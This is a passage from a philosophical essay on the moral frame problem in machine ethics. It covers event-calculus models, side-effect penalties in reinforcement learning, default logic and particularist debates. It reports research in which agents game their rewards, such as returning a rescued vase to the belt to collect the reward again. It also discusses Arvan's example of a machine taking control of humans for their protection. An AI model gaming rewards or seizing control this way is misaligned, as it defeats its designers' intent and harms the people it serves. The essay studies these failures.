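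The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a convenient language for chains of effects. In this calculus, events start and stop properties at numbered points in time, and most properties persist until an event stops them. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, added *automatic events*, which happen without any action by the agent once their preconditions hold. With this device, one law is enough for falling towers. If x is falling and y is standing within reach of x, then x knocks y over and y starts to fall. M1's order then has the following results:

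- At step 0, M1 goes straight with the green tower ahead, and the green tower starts to fall.
- At step 1, the green tower is falling and the red one is standing within reach, so the green tower knocks the red one over.
- At step 2, the red tower is no longer standing, and M1 has broken its rule.

A row of ten towers would need no further laws. The simulation runs forwards, as R1D1's deductions did, so if someone has written a law about wheels, the machine will also compute how often they turn. But it does no computation for things that stay the same, such as the colour of the walls.

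### A program that derives consequences

Berreby and colleagues tested their program on the trolley problem. They placed the train on section 0 of the main track, five workmen on section 4, one person on section 3 of a side track, and an onlooker on a bridge. They wrote rules under which the switch moves the train to the side track, a moving train advances one section at each step, and a train crashes into any people on its section, which kills them and stops the train. They did not include a rule that pulling the switch kills one person.

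The program derived from these laws that, after the switch, the train would hit the person on the side track at step 4, and that the switch would prevent the crash with the five. When the agent instead pushed the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track, the program derived that there would be a crash at step 2 and that this crash would prevent the later one.

The program then applied the doctrine of double effect, which can permit an act that has a good and a bad effect. The act itself must not be bad, the bad effect must be neither intended nor a means to the good one, and the good effect must be at least as weighty as the bad one. The program permitted the switch and forbade the push, because the onlooker's death was the means of saving the five. Unlike the model by Lindner and colleagues, it reached this result by tracing the causal chain, without a label marking pushing as bad.

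The printed output for the switch contains a mistake. The train's first move along the main track and the switch both take effect at step 0, so at step 1 the train is on both tracks at once. It does not kill the five because the program allows only one automatic event at a time and gives priority to the move along the side track. The verdict is still as expected, but the mistake shows how easy it is to get the laws of even a tiny world wrong.

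*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) describes a larger system made of four modules. The *action model* contains the initial situation and the laws, and simulates what happens after an act. The *causal model* traces which events led to which, and neither of these two modules contains any ethics. A *model of the Good* then classes events as good or bad and gives them weights, and a *model of the Right* uses these results to determine which acts are permissible. A designer can replace one module and keep the rest, for instance to compare two ethical theories on the same simulation.

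The test case is a doctor who must choose among three experimental treatments for a serious disease. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The other patients' condition does not change. Thirty of Gamma's 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients who die. The program judged the treatments by eight principles, using two models of the Good. In one, helpfulness is the only value, so cures count as good and deaths as bad. In the other, an event that involves people is bad if it violates the right to life and good if it does not.

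| Principle | An act is impermissible if | Permitted, judged by helpfulness | Permitted, judged by the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely detrimental actions | it has bad consequences and no good ones | all three | all three |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another act's worst | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits against costs | its bad consequences outweigh its good ones | Beta, Gamma | all three |
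| Act utilitarianism | another act has better consequences overall | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a rule that does more harm than good | all three | all three |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | none | none |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it affects people in a way that was not its aim | none | none |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, uses harm as a means, or does more harm than good | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

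The utilitarian verdict changes from Gamma to Alpha because patients who stay ill count differently under helpfulness and the right to life. They count for nothing under helpfulness, so Gamma wins with a score of 20 (50 cures minus 30 deaths). The right to life counts them as good because nobody has killed them, which gives Alpha 60 (80 minus 20) and Gamma 40 (70 minus 30). The simulated events are the same in both cases, and the causal modules can't determine whether leaving someone ill is neutral or good, so a person has to decide.

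The doctrine of double effect forbids Gamma under both models because the program finds a causal chain from deaths to cures. The programmers created that chain by writing a line that says deaths in the Gamma group benefit an equal number of patients. They could instead have entered the totals a hospital might well have recorded, 50 cured and 30 dead, as direct effects of the treatment. The sums would have been the same, but there would have been no such chain, and the doctrine would have permitted Gamma. Nothing in the output would have shown that a causal law was missing.

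Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, who developed the framework further, acknowledge this in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022). They think formalising a situation with all its relevant subtleties is as hard as formalising the moral principles. Their example is an agent deciding whether a vaccine should be compulsory. At first the question seems to pit personal liberty against collective safety, but it changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group.

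They also criticise systems that compare the world before and after an act and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the train arrives, such a system attributes the death to whoever controls the switch. A causal model can avoid that mistake. It can also deal with harms with more than one sufficient cause. Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate this with two factories on a lake, one making speakers and the other life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's waste is normally harmless, but its treatment plant has broken down, so either factory's waste would now be enough to leave a village without drinking water. Both factories start up at the same time. The researchers' definition counts both as causes, although the village would have lost its water even if one had stayed shut. A machine could reach this result only if its description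 of the situation included the state of the treatment plant.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) uses a different extension of the event calculus, which earlier work had applied to reasoning about false beliefs. Briggs thought M1 would need a similar ability to deal with a lying operator. Such extensions let a machine derive more from what its designers wrote down, but they do not supply the causal laws that the designers left out.

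Premise (2) is therefore false within a complete description, but no bounded list guarantees that a description is complete. The method also does not help with normative relevance. Regression leaves out both the colour of the walls and the toddler behind the operator's tower, because no rule leads to either.

### Penalising change

A different approach treats every change as suspect, whether or not a rule mentions it. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will learn to knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would also need penalties for harming lamps, cables, pets and anything else in the robot's way.

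Dario Amodei and colleagues described this difficulty in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and said in a footnote that it seemed related to the frame problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues drew the same connection in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). In both problems, a designer would like to replace an endless list of things that stay the same with one general default. The two defaults differ in that the law of inertia lets a robot assume that the vase is still intact, whereas a side-effect penalty is supposed to make the robot keep it intact.

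Amodei and colleagues gave a reason to expect that a general default might work. Side effects tend to disturb a state of affairs that may reflect human preferences, so they are probably bad on average, and knocking over furniture is a bad idea in most tasks. The hard part is to define "change to the environment". Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

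Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how much deviation matters. An agent with a suitable β will walk round a vase, because that takes only a little extra time, but will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

Their own measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of options:

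d(s; s′) = (1/N) × the sum, over all N states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In its simplest form, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't. Suppose M1's room contains a red tower and a green one, and M1 can topple towers but not rebuild them. Leaving aside M1's own position, the room has four states. While both towers stand, M1 can reach all four. After toppling the red tower, it can reach only the two in which that tower is down, so d is 0.5. After toppling both, it can reach only one, so d is 0.75. With β at 10, the penalty for toppling one tower is 5 points. M1 will not topple a tower to save one second, which is worth 1 point, but it will if the operator's order is worth 20. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for toppling one tower or both, so an agent that has already toppled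 one has no reason to leave the other standing.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds for 10,000 episodes each, and scored them from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalised for changes from the starting state, in which the sushi was uneaten, learned to take the dish off the belt and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The penalty made behaviour worse because, like the systems that Sarmiento and colleagues criticise, it counted a change that somebody else was about to make.

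Krakovna and colleagues then took as the baseline what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. This protected the customer's lunch but failed in a test with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earned a reward for rescuing the vase, which would otherwise have fallen off the end and broken. Since the vase was broken in the baseline, several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The best results came from a *stepwise* baseline, which is reset at each step to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest act. With this baseline, relative reachability did well in all three main test worlds.

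The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks the damage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen later if the agent did nothing more. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) shows that such simulations still miss some delayed effects, and that the stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to close a door it has opened. It recommends a baseline in which the agent never acted, but that kind of baseline led agents to put the vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both restore what would have been there without the agent, so the agent cannot use distance from that baseline to work out that we want only the first.

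"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If side effects are measured against that crash, spilling coffee all over the car does not count as one.

### Which changes count

The result of relative reachability depends on how the designer has divided the world into states, even though giving every state the same weight appears neutral. Suppose a description of M1's room contains a toddler, who is either unhurt or permanently injured, and a tower of two cans, each of which is either up or down for good. That makes eight states. Injuring the toddler puts four of them out of reach, so d is 0.5. Toppling both cans puts six out of reach, so d is 0.75. M1 would therefore choose injuring the toddler over toppling both cans, because the designer described the cans separately.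 Fodor used fridgeons to show that "most things stay the same" depends on a choice of properties, and the same is true of "as little change as possible".

The obvious remedy is to give more weight to the states whose reachability we value more, and Krakovna and colleagues propose learning these weights from human feedback. This seems sensible, but if the weights are what make a toddler count for more than two cans, then most of the moral judgment is in the weights rather than in the measure of change. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) comes close to stating the moral frame problem when it says that an agent must understand the value of everything in its environment relative to its objective, including things that don't affect its reward.

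In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a more flexible measure called attainable utility preservation. As Krakovna and colleagues present it, the agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real one, and its penalty is the average change in how much of each auxiliary reward it could still obtain. This avoids counting states directly, but someone has to choose the auxiliary rewards. If none of them depends on the toddler, the agent may receive no penalty for injuring her.

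In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to get the missing values from the environment. They assumed that people have already arranged the starting state to suit their preferences, so an agent can learn something about those preferences from that state. A tower of cans in the middle of a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to letting an agent find out what matters without being told, though it works only for things people have had time to arrange. Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent using this method to interfere with others' activities, since the method also takes the starting state as its baseline.

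All these penalties have one advantage over M1's rule, which is that they can count a permanent injury to the toddler against an act even though no rule mentions her. They can do this only if she is in the agent's description of the world. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider such gaps in an agent's model inevitable in complex settings, whether people write the model by hand or a machine learns it. The exact form of relative reachability also requires the agent to work out which states it can reach from each state, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that this is not feasible in anything more complex than a grid world.

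Recent work has moved from change in general to harm. A policy with the best average outcome can still be bad for particular people, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem. It counts an individual as harmed when an action leaves them worse off than an alternative action would have, and it measures both how often this happens and how much they lose. The method adjusts the recorded outcomes for this harm, then trains a policy on the adjusted data. In numerical tests, this made the policies significantly safer. The Gamma treatment has the best total when judged by helpfulness, but under this definition it harms 30 out of every 100 patients if those who die would have lived without it.

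Under this definition, a change is harmful only if it leaves someone worse off, so breaking an egg is not in itself a harm. But applying the definition requires a measure of how well off each person is, and it will miss any harm that the measure leaves out. For example, a hospital that recorded only survival would find no harm in a treatment that kept every patient alive but left half of them in constant pain.

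## Rules about relevance: exceptions, defaults and moral salience

The methods for tracing side effects all depend on a person to decide beforehand which effects matter. Rules about relevance are meant to let the machine work out for itself which features of a new situation to consider. Premise (5) of the argument implies that such rules cannot succeed, because the machine would need a further rule to recognise when each one applies. Logicians and philosophers have proposed them anyway, and some of their proposals do better than the premise suggests.

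### Exceptions that nobody has listed

The simplest rules about relevance are exceptions. Suppose a care robot has the rule "Keep your promises" and has promised a patient to collect her tablets by five o'clock. On the way it finds a stranger injured in the road. The robot's designer can add "unless someone needs urgent help", but that does not cover a promise the patient has cancelled, or one that somebody obtained by threats. Nobody can list all the circumstances that would defeat the rule, a difficulty logicians call the *qualification problem*.

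In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Even if we add so many conditions that the rule for using a rowboat becomes almost impossible to apply, someone will still think of another.

McCarthy develops the point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. Once the puzzle-setter has excluded bridges, the man proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy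 thought it would be cheating to add to the puzzle that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people solve the puzzle without being told this.

McCarthy's own solution, circumscription, has the machine assume that the only things with a certain property are those it can show to have it. The designer writes that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and lists some things that would, such as a leak. If the machine cannot derive from its facts that anything prevents the crossing, it assumes that nothing does and concludes that the boat can cross. If it then learns of a leak, it withdraws that conclusion, which makes the reasoning non-monotonic.

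McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied the method to "abnormality", which gives designers an all-purpose way to write "unless something abnormal holds". The care robot's rules might then be:

1. If the robot has promised to do x, and nothing about that promise is abnormal, it ought to do x. In symbols, Promised(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Ought(x).
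2. If the robot comes across an injured person while on its way to do x, the promise to do x is abnormal.
3. The robot has promised to collect the tablets.

To circumscribe abnormality is to assume that no promise is abnormal unless the rules and the known facts imply that it is. Nothing in these three lines implies that the promise about the tablets is abnormal, so the robot concludes that it ought to collect them. Then it sees the injured stranger and stores that fact. Line 2 now makes the promise abnormal, so line 1 no longer applies and the robot withdraws its conclusion.

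Now suppose there is no stranger, but the robot receives a notice that the manufacturer has recalled the tablets because they are contaminated. The robot also stores this fact, as R1 stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon. But no line connects recalls with abnormality, so the robot still concludes that it ought to collect the tablets.

McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account. Circumscription can serve as a rule of inference in a puzzle, where by convention there is nothing else to consider. On a real river bank it is only a rule of conjecture, and a sensible person would treat its result as a hypothesis. He added that a program would need domain-specific heuristics to decide which conjectures to make and when to withdraw them. Wheeler thought these heuristics would need further heuristics to choose among them.

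Default reasoning is still an advance on R2D1, which had to derive each irrelevant implication before it could ignore it. The care robot can assume the pharmacy is there without considering whether a sea monster has swallowed it. It checks only for the exceptions on its list, so the length of its search depends on the length of the list, however complicated the world is. McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace defaults, because people form a normal picture of the river before they think of a bridge or a sea monster, let alone ask how likely either is.

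The phrase "something abnormal" also makes it harder to separate factual from normative relevance. In its ordinary sense, it covers recalled tablets, cancelled promises and anything else that could count against keeping a promise. Every such feature then helps settle whether a stored rule's condition is met, which makes it factually relevant. But the robot gets its only meaning of "abnormal" from the lines its designer wrote, and none of them mentions a recall.

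### Lying to a murderer

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) applied this kind of reasoning to an old dispute about lying. In Ganascia's version, someone in occupied France is hiding a friend, and the Gestapo ask where the friend is. Kant held that one must tell the truth even to a murderer. The French writer Benjamin Constant replied that there are many moral principles and one should apply whichever best suits the situation.

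Ganascia wrote programs for these two positions and for a third based on Aristotle. He used answer set programming, a language with two kinds of negation. One kind means that a statement is false, and the other, *negation as failure*, means only that the program cannot prove the statement.

The Aristotelian program chooses the act whose worst consequence is least bad. When Ganascia specified only that lying and murder are bad, half of the program's solutions involved telling the truth and half involved lying. Adding a line ranking murder as worse than lying removed the truthful solutions. Ganascia points out that nothing in the system justifies this ranking.

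His Kantian program accepts a rule of conduct only if there would still be someone to trust when everybody followed it. A right to lie fails this test, so the program tells the truth and the friend dies. Constant's program tells the truth unless the listener does not deserve it, which is the case when the worst consequence of telling him the truth is worse than a lie. This program always lies to the murderer.

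Constant's exception is better than a list because it isn't limited to murderers or the Gestapo and would cover a blackmailer equally well. But the program needs information about what the truth would lead to, and Ganascia supplies it himself in a line stating that telling the truth leads to murder. Without that line, the program could not prove that the listener does not deserve the truth, so it would tell the truth. The program also doesn't check what the lie might lead to. If the friend has climbed out of a window, the lie might send the murderer into the garden where the friend is hiding.

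Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, also considered non-monotonic logic as a way to mechanise Kant's ethics. He thought a rule-based theory suited machines because rules are computationally tractable, and he compared three views of how Kant's test works. In the simplest, the machine deduces actions from facts and checks for consistency. The second adds common-sense reasoning with a non-monotonic logic. The third treats moral deliberation as something like belief revision, in which a reasoner who accepts a new belief gives up old ones that conflict with it. Non-monotonic logic would allow a maxim such as "I tell the truth" to have unstated exceptions, which would soften Kant's verdict about the murderer, but it would not determine which features of an act the maxim should mention.

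Some Kantians prefer to avoid unstated exceptions. Wright argues in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* that a logic for legal duties should expose conflicts between them instead of working around them, so that people can qualify the duties explicitly. A robot with the plain rules "keep promises" and "help the injured" would then report a conflict when it met the stranger, and somebody would have to decide which duty takes priority. Others could criticise that moral judgment. However, the robot would miss the recalled tablets, because a conflict appears only when it has rules on both sides.

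The philosopher John Horty builds a general theory of reasons on default logic in *Reasons as Defaults*. A default is a rule that supports a conclusion unless something defeats it, and in Horty's theory, defaults provide reasons. The promise gives the robot a reason to walk on, and the injury a reason to stop. An order of priority settles such conflicts, and the robot can work out the order from further defaults, such as "urgent medical needs come before errands".

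Horty's theory also distinguishes reasons that are outweighed from reasons that are excluded. The stranger's injury outweighs the promise, but the promise is still a reason, and the robot may owe the patient an apology. If the patient has cancelled her order, another default removes the promise from consideration.

Default reasoning stops Dreyfus's regress, even though rules that rank other rules seem to start it. In a system like Horty's, the ranking rules belong to the same finite set as the rules they rank, and the machine applies all of them by matching their conditions against its stored facts. It needs no further rule for the matching, just as Achilles needed none to draw his inference. But the machine gets no sign when a rule is missing from the set.

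### Holton's "That's it"

Richard Holton reached the same difficulty from moral philosophy, in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002). Particularists, who deny that morality depends on general principles, often argue that any principle has exceptions. For any principle that acts of a certain kind are right, one can think of a further feature that would make such an act wrong, and if one amends the principle, one can find another exception. Adding a premise cannot make a valid deductive argument invalid, so these exceptions seem to show that no principle, together with the facts, ever entails a moral verdict.

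Holton's remedy is to add a premise, which he calls "That's it". It states that no other true principle and facts supersede the ones in the argument. Every principle contains the same clause as a condition:

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

If the killing is in self-defence, the argument is still valid but its third line is false. A different argument then applies, with self-defence among its premises. Holton can therefore keep classical logic while accepting that there are always more exceptions. In his view, each correct moral verdict follows from some finite set of true principles, but no single finite set yields every verdict. He compares this with arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths, although each truth follows from some such set.

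Holton's premise, "That's it", closes a moral argument much as a closed-world assumption closes a database. If an airline's timetable lists no Sunday flight to Oslo, a program that makes this assumption answers that there isn't one, whether or not the timetable is complete. But "That's it" is a claim about the world, so anyone who asserts it about a killing in self-defence is mistaken, even if they never considered self-defence.

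Holton accepts that nobody can be certain that the claim is true if there are infinitely many facts and principles, and he considers this much scepticism healthy. He also points out that other theories need something similar. A utilitarian must know that a list of pleasures and pains is complete, just as someone who wants to talk to the most influential guest at a party must know that she has heard about all the guests.

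People can act without certainty. In a small enough world, such as a party where one can look round the room, looking gives good reason to believe the part of Holton's premise that concerns facts. The part about principles is harder to check, because someone who has overlooked an important moral principle will find "That's it" just as convincing as someone who has overlooked nothing.

A technical problem that Holton discusses shows how much the "that's it" premise assumes. The absurd principle "If something is a killing, and that's it, you should do it" ought to be false. But there is also the more detailed principle "If something is a killing, and grass is green, and that's it, you shouldn't do it." Since grass is green, the detailed principle supersedes the absurd one in every case, so "that's it" never holds for the absurd one. In classical logic, a conditional whose condition never holds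 is true, so the absurd principle comes out true.

Holton answers that a principle with an unnecessary clause about grass is not a moral principle at all, though he admits that the details are not obvious. The answer seems sensible, but applying it requires knowing which clauses are unnecessary, and so which features are morally relevant. This does little harm to Holton's project, because he wants principles for justifying verdicts and says that they provide nothing like a decision procedure. A machine, however, has to reach the verdict. It would need a way to tell when the "that's it" clause holds, and a rule for this would have to cover the features that its other rules had left out, so the clause would not end the regress.

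### Yellow shoelaces

The result of Kant's test depends on how the agent describes the act, as with the care robot that called a tablet a sweet. Barbara Herman, a scholar of Kant's ethics, answers that moral agents see situations through *rules of moral salience*. These rules have the form "x is morally salient", where x may be lying, stealing or helping someone, and they derive from Kant's principle that one must always treat people as ends. They pick out the features that the maxim has to mention but do not determine what to do, since the verdict comes from the test. *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020) sets out Herman's view and argues against it.

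Tsu objects that a person can have only a finite number of these rules, whereas any feature can be salient in the right context. Nobody's list of salience rules would mention shoelaces or Tuesdays, for example, but both can matter morally. The colour of a man's shoelaces is normally unimportant, but it matters if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones on their date. Doing something on a Tuesday can matter if the funeral of a friend who died saving his life is that day.

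Tsu rejects the reply that only the promise matters and the shoelaces merely seem to, because a man could then regard his promise as important without seeing any importance in what he had promised. It is hard to believe that such a man takes promises seriously, and Tsu thinks Herman would agree. Herman could say instead that people who are really committed to promises are sensitive to what they have promised, shoelaces included. Tsu answers that the man might be too tired after a day's work to notice his laces. If he puts on the yellow ones as soon as his girlfriend reminds him, he was committed to the rule all along, but the rule did not make him see what mattered.

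The example of the tired man shows that people sometimes fail to apply their rules, which is poor evidence that the rules are incomplete. A machine does not get tired, and a rule about the content of promises works rather well for it. The designer writes "whatever I have promised is salient" once, with a variable in place of the content. When the machine promises to wear yellow laces, the laces become the variable's value, and the machine finds them by working backwards from the rule, as M1 found the tower on its left. One rule can pick out an unlimited number of features, much as a finite grammar produces an unlimited number of sentences. The funeral example does not require a rule about Tuesdays, but it does require a longer chain of inference, from gratitude to the ceremony to its date.

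Tsu also argues that a feature on Herman's list sometimes does not matter. He says that causing pain is not salient when a nurse draws blood for a cholesterol test, and neither is lying in a game whose rules allow bluffing. He borrows from the philosopher John McDowell the idea that morally salient things may have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. If so, a rule of salience will sometimes pick out a feature with no moral importance, which Tsu calls "moral hallucination". According to Tsu, Herman accepts that her rules leave out exceptions, because very complex rules could not guide anyone.

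False alarms do less damage in a rule about what to notice than in a rule about what to do. A robot that registers the pain of the needle and then proceeds loses a fraction of a second, and one might prefer it to register the pain, as a good nurse would. It would take a very large number of false alarms to put the robot in R2D1's position. Missed features are much more serious, and McDowell's idea is a greater threat here. A rule about promises covers the case of the shoelaces, but nobody has shown that everything morally relevant derives from promises, harm, gratitude and a few other things that a designer could describe to a machine. Herman's rules stop the regress for the features they cover, but nothing guarantees that they cover enough.

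### Features that change sides

According to holism about reasons, the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. If so, a complete list of salient features would not be enough to tell a machine how each feature counts in a given case. Garrett Cullity discusses the standard example in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory*. That someone would enjoy doing something is normally a reason to do it, but if they enjoy humiliating another person, their enjoyment counts against it. Opponents of holism reply that the reason in the ordinary case was really *innocent* enjoyment, which always counts in favour. Cullity defends a moderate view, on which only some considerations vary in this way. The dispute makes little practical difference for a machine, because it has to check for cruelty before counting the enjoyment as a reason, whichever description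 its designer uses.

Holism could in principle make the designer's task unmanageable. Suppose 20 other features can each be present or absent, and any combination of them can change how enjoyment counts. The designer would need over a million entries for enjoyment alone.

Holton uses the example of a compost heap to argue that holism excludes a finite set of principles only if infinitely many considerations are also involved. Alkaline material is good for the worms if the heap is too acidic and bad for them if it is already alkaline, but a gardener can work out which applies from a few principles about the conditions in which worms thrive. Horty's defaults support Holton, since a finite set of them can let a promise count in one case and not in another.

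Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge are holists who think that there must be a finite and manageable set of moral principles. Tsu reports that, in a 2006 book, they argue from the fact that people with practical wisdom reliably notice the morally relevant features of their circumstances. These people have limited minds, so they could not be so reliable if the features that could be relevant were infinite or too many to manage. The number must therefore be manageable, and principles can specify the features. They have in mind something like the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, with the exceptions to each one spelled out.

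Tsu tries to spell out the exceptions for promises. Keeping a promise counts in favour of an act, unless someone extracted the promise by force. But if I force a violent man to promise not to harm the innocent, his promise should still count. A promise to strangle a neighbour's cat should not count, so one might add "unless its content is immoral". That does not cover a promise the other person has released you from, or a foolish promise to yourself. The exceptions may be finite, but Tsu doubts that anyone could manage them for promises and all the other duties. One could shorten the list to "unless there is a good explanation why not", but the rule would then be a mere default, which particularists are happy to accept.

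He also denies that wise people need such a list. Only a few relevant features are present on any one occasion, as McKeever and Ridge themselves admit, and a wise person has to be sensitive only to those. An experienced art critic can notice what matters in a painting, although the features that could matter in one painting or another may be endless. Tsu adds that when he promises to meet his wife for dinner, it never crosses his mind to check whether anyone has coerced him.

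Tsu's point about occasions is a good answer to McKeever and Ridge, because people can be reliable in the situations they meet without a list of everything that could matter. It helps a designer much less, because the machine still has to find the few relevant features among the enormous number present on an occasion. Tsu attributes this ability in people to a moral sensitivity that they acquire with a shared form of life and that a neural network might explain. He considers the frame problem a problem for AI and not for human beings. Dennett would have agreed that people cope, but he thought their success still needed explaining.

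The dinner promise is weak evidence about how people judge what is morally relevant. Tsu might use a rule about coercion without noticing, just as Dennett used his knowledge of friction without noticing when he made a sandwich. A program also doesn't need to check for coercion each time, because its designer can make it consider the exception only when it receives a matching fact.

Particularists who hold that any feature can be a reason in a suitable context face a further difficulty. Their view seems to give promises and the colour of shoelaces the same status, so a machine would have no grounds for considering promises first. Some particularists reply that certain features are reasons by default, while others become reasons only in special circumstances. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that nearly every way of drawing this distinction is either implausible or too weak to help, and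 recommends giving up the view that anything can be a reason. A designer still needs at least a rough version of the distinction, because the machine has to consider some features before others.

### Principles that generate questions

Another way to avoid listing exceptions is to give the machine a few very general principles and let it work out what each one requires it to check. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a procedure for this. The machine represents an act as an *action plan*, which consists of the agent's reasons and the action they are supposed to justify. In their main example, someone sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one:

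I want an item on display, and I can get away with taking it ⇒ I will take it

Their generalisation principle is a version of Kant's test. It requires that the agent can rationally believe it possible for everyone to whom her reasons apply to act on them while they still apply to her and she acts on them too. Applied to the thief's reasons, the principle yields a *test proposition*, roughly that she could still get away with taking the watch if everyone in her position stole. This is an ordinary factual claim, which one could check by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. They would presumably install better security, in which case the test proposition is false and the theft is wrong.

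The same procedure applies to an ambulance's plan to use its siren whenever that would shorten a trip. The procedure tests whether sirens would still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip. If surveys or a learning system indicate that drivers would start to ignore sirens, the plan fails.

Kim and colleagues add principles of utility and autonomy. The autonomy principle forbids a plan that the agent must rationally believe to be inconsistent with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. This principle would have helped M1 with the toddler behind the operator's tower. Knocking the cans onto her is inconsistent with almost anything she might be about to do, so she would be factually relevant even though no rule mentions toddlers. But M1 would still have to predict where the cans would fall.

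This goes further than regression did with M1's rule about towers, because general principles generate questions about people and situations that no designer had thought of. But the questions depend on the reasons in the plan. Kim and colleagues require the plan to contain the most general conditions that the agent believes justify the act, so the plan refers to an item on display rather than a watch. They concede that a real thief may have further reasons, such as the shop's ability to bear the loss easily. Unlike a human thief, who has her reasons before anyone tests them, a robot has only the reasons that its designer or planning program has written down.

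Suppose the ambulance's plan had also included the condition that the patient's life is in danger. The test would then be whether sirens would still work if ambulances used them in emergencies, and the plan would presumably pass. Both plans could describe the same trip, so the procedure moves the regress to the choice of reasons. A machine that had to choose its own reasons would need to know which features of the trip were relevant. This may not be a problem for Kim and colleagues, who designed the tests for plans already in a rule base.

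### Rigid and flexible readings

General principles also contain words such as "harm" and "respect", which a machine has to interpret. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that all three ways of handling this have serious problems. Designers can give the machine a rigid interpretation, let it choose among several, or have it learn one from human behaviour.

For the rigid option, Arvan imagines cautious programmers who interpret Kant's requirement to treat people as ends as a ban on using physical force against anyone who is not attacking someone else. The machine then may not drag a person off an unsafe bridge. The programmers could add an exception for rescues, but Arvan replies that this only postpones the problem, because people do not agree on any list of exceptions.

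A machine that is free to interpret its principles may interpret them horribly. Arvan's example is the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm decides to enslave them for their own protection. Its designers could forbid that interpretation, but Arvan thinks a complete ban would again be too rigid, since a machine might be justified in taking control for a while if this were the only way to prevent a nuclear war. He expects a machine that learns its interpretations from human behaviour to reproduce human wrongdoing, and to magnify it if the machine is more capable than people are. He proposes that machines settle interpretations as he believes people do, by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another.

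The trilemma is most convincing for a machine that might face any moral question. Arvan supports it with long-standing disputes over matters such as torture and abortion, but a robot that collects tablets may work for years under a rigid reading of "harm" without encountering either. For a machine with wide responsibilities, the choice between rigid and flexible readings repeats premise (5), this time for the meanings of words. A rigid reading needs no further rule, but it will sometimes be wrong. If the machine chooses its own reading, something has to guide the choice, and if that is a rule, the machine must interpret it too.

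Premise (5) is therefore too strong, because it implies that the problem returns whenever the test of relevance is a rule. A machine can apply defaults, salience rules and fixed definitions without consulting anything further, so these stop the regress. The regress continues with "That's it", with reasons that the machine must select for itself, and with words that it is free to interpret, because each requires a further judgment about relevance. A defender of the argument can fall back on a weaker premise, that any finite set of rules about relevance will leave out something that matters, as the care robot's rules left out the recalled tablets. This premise is a claim about morality and no longer describes a regress. It is true only if no finite list can cover everything that matters morally.

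## Codifiability: does the problem show that morality has no complete set of rules?

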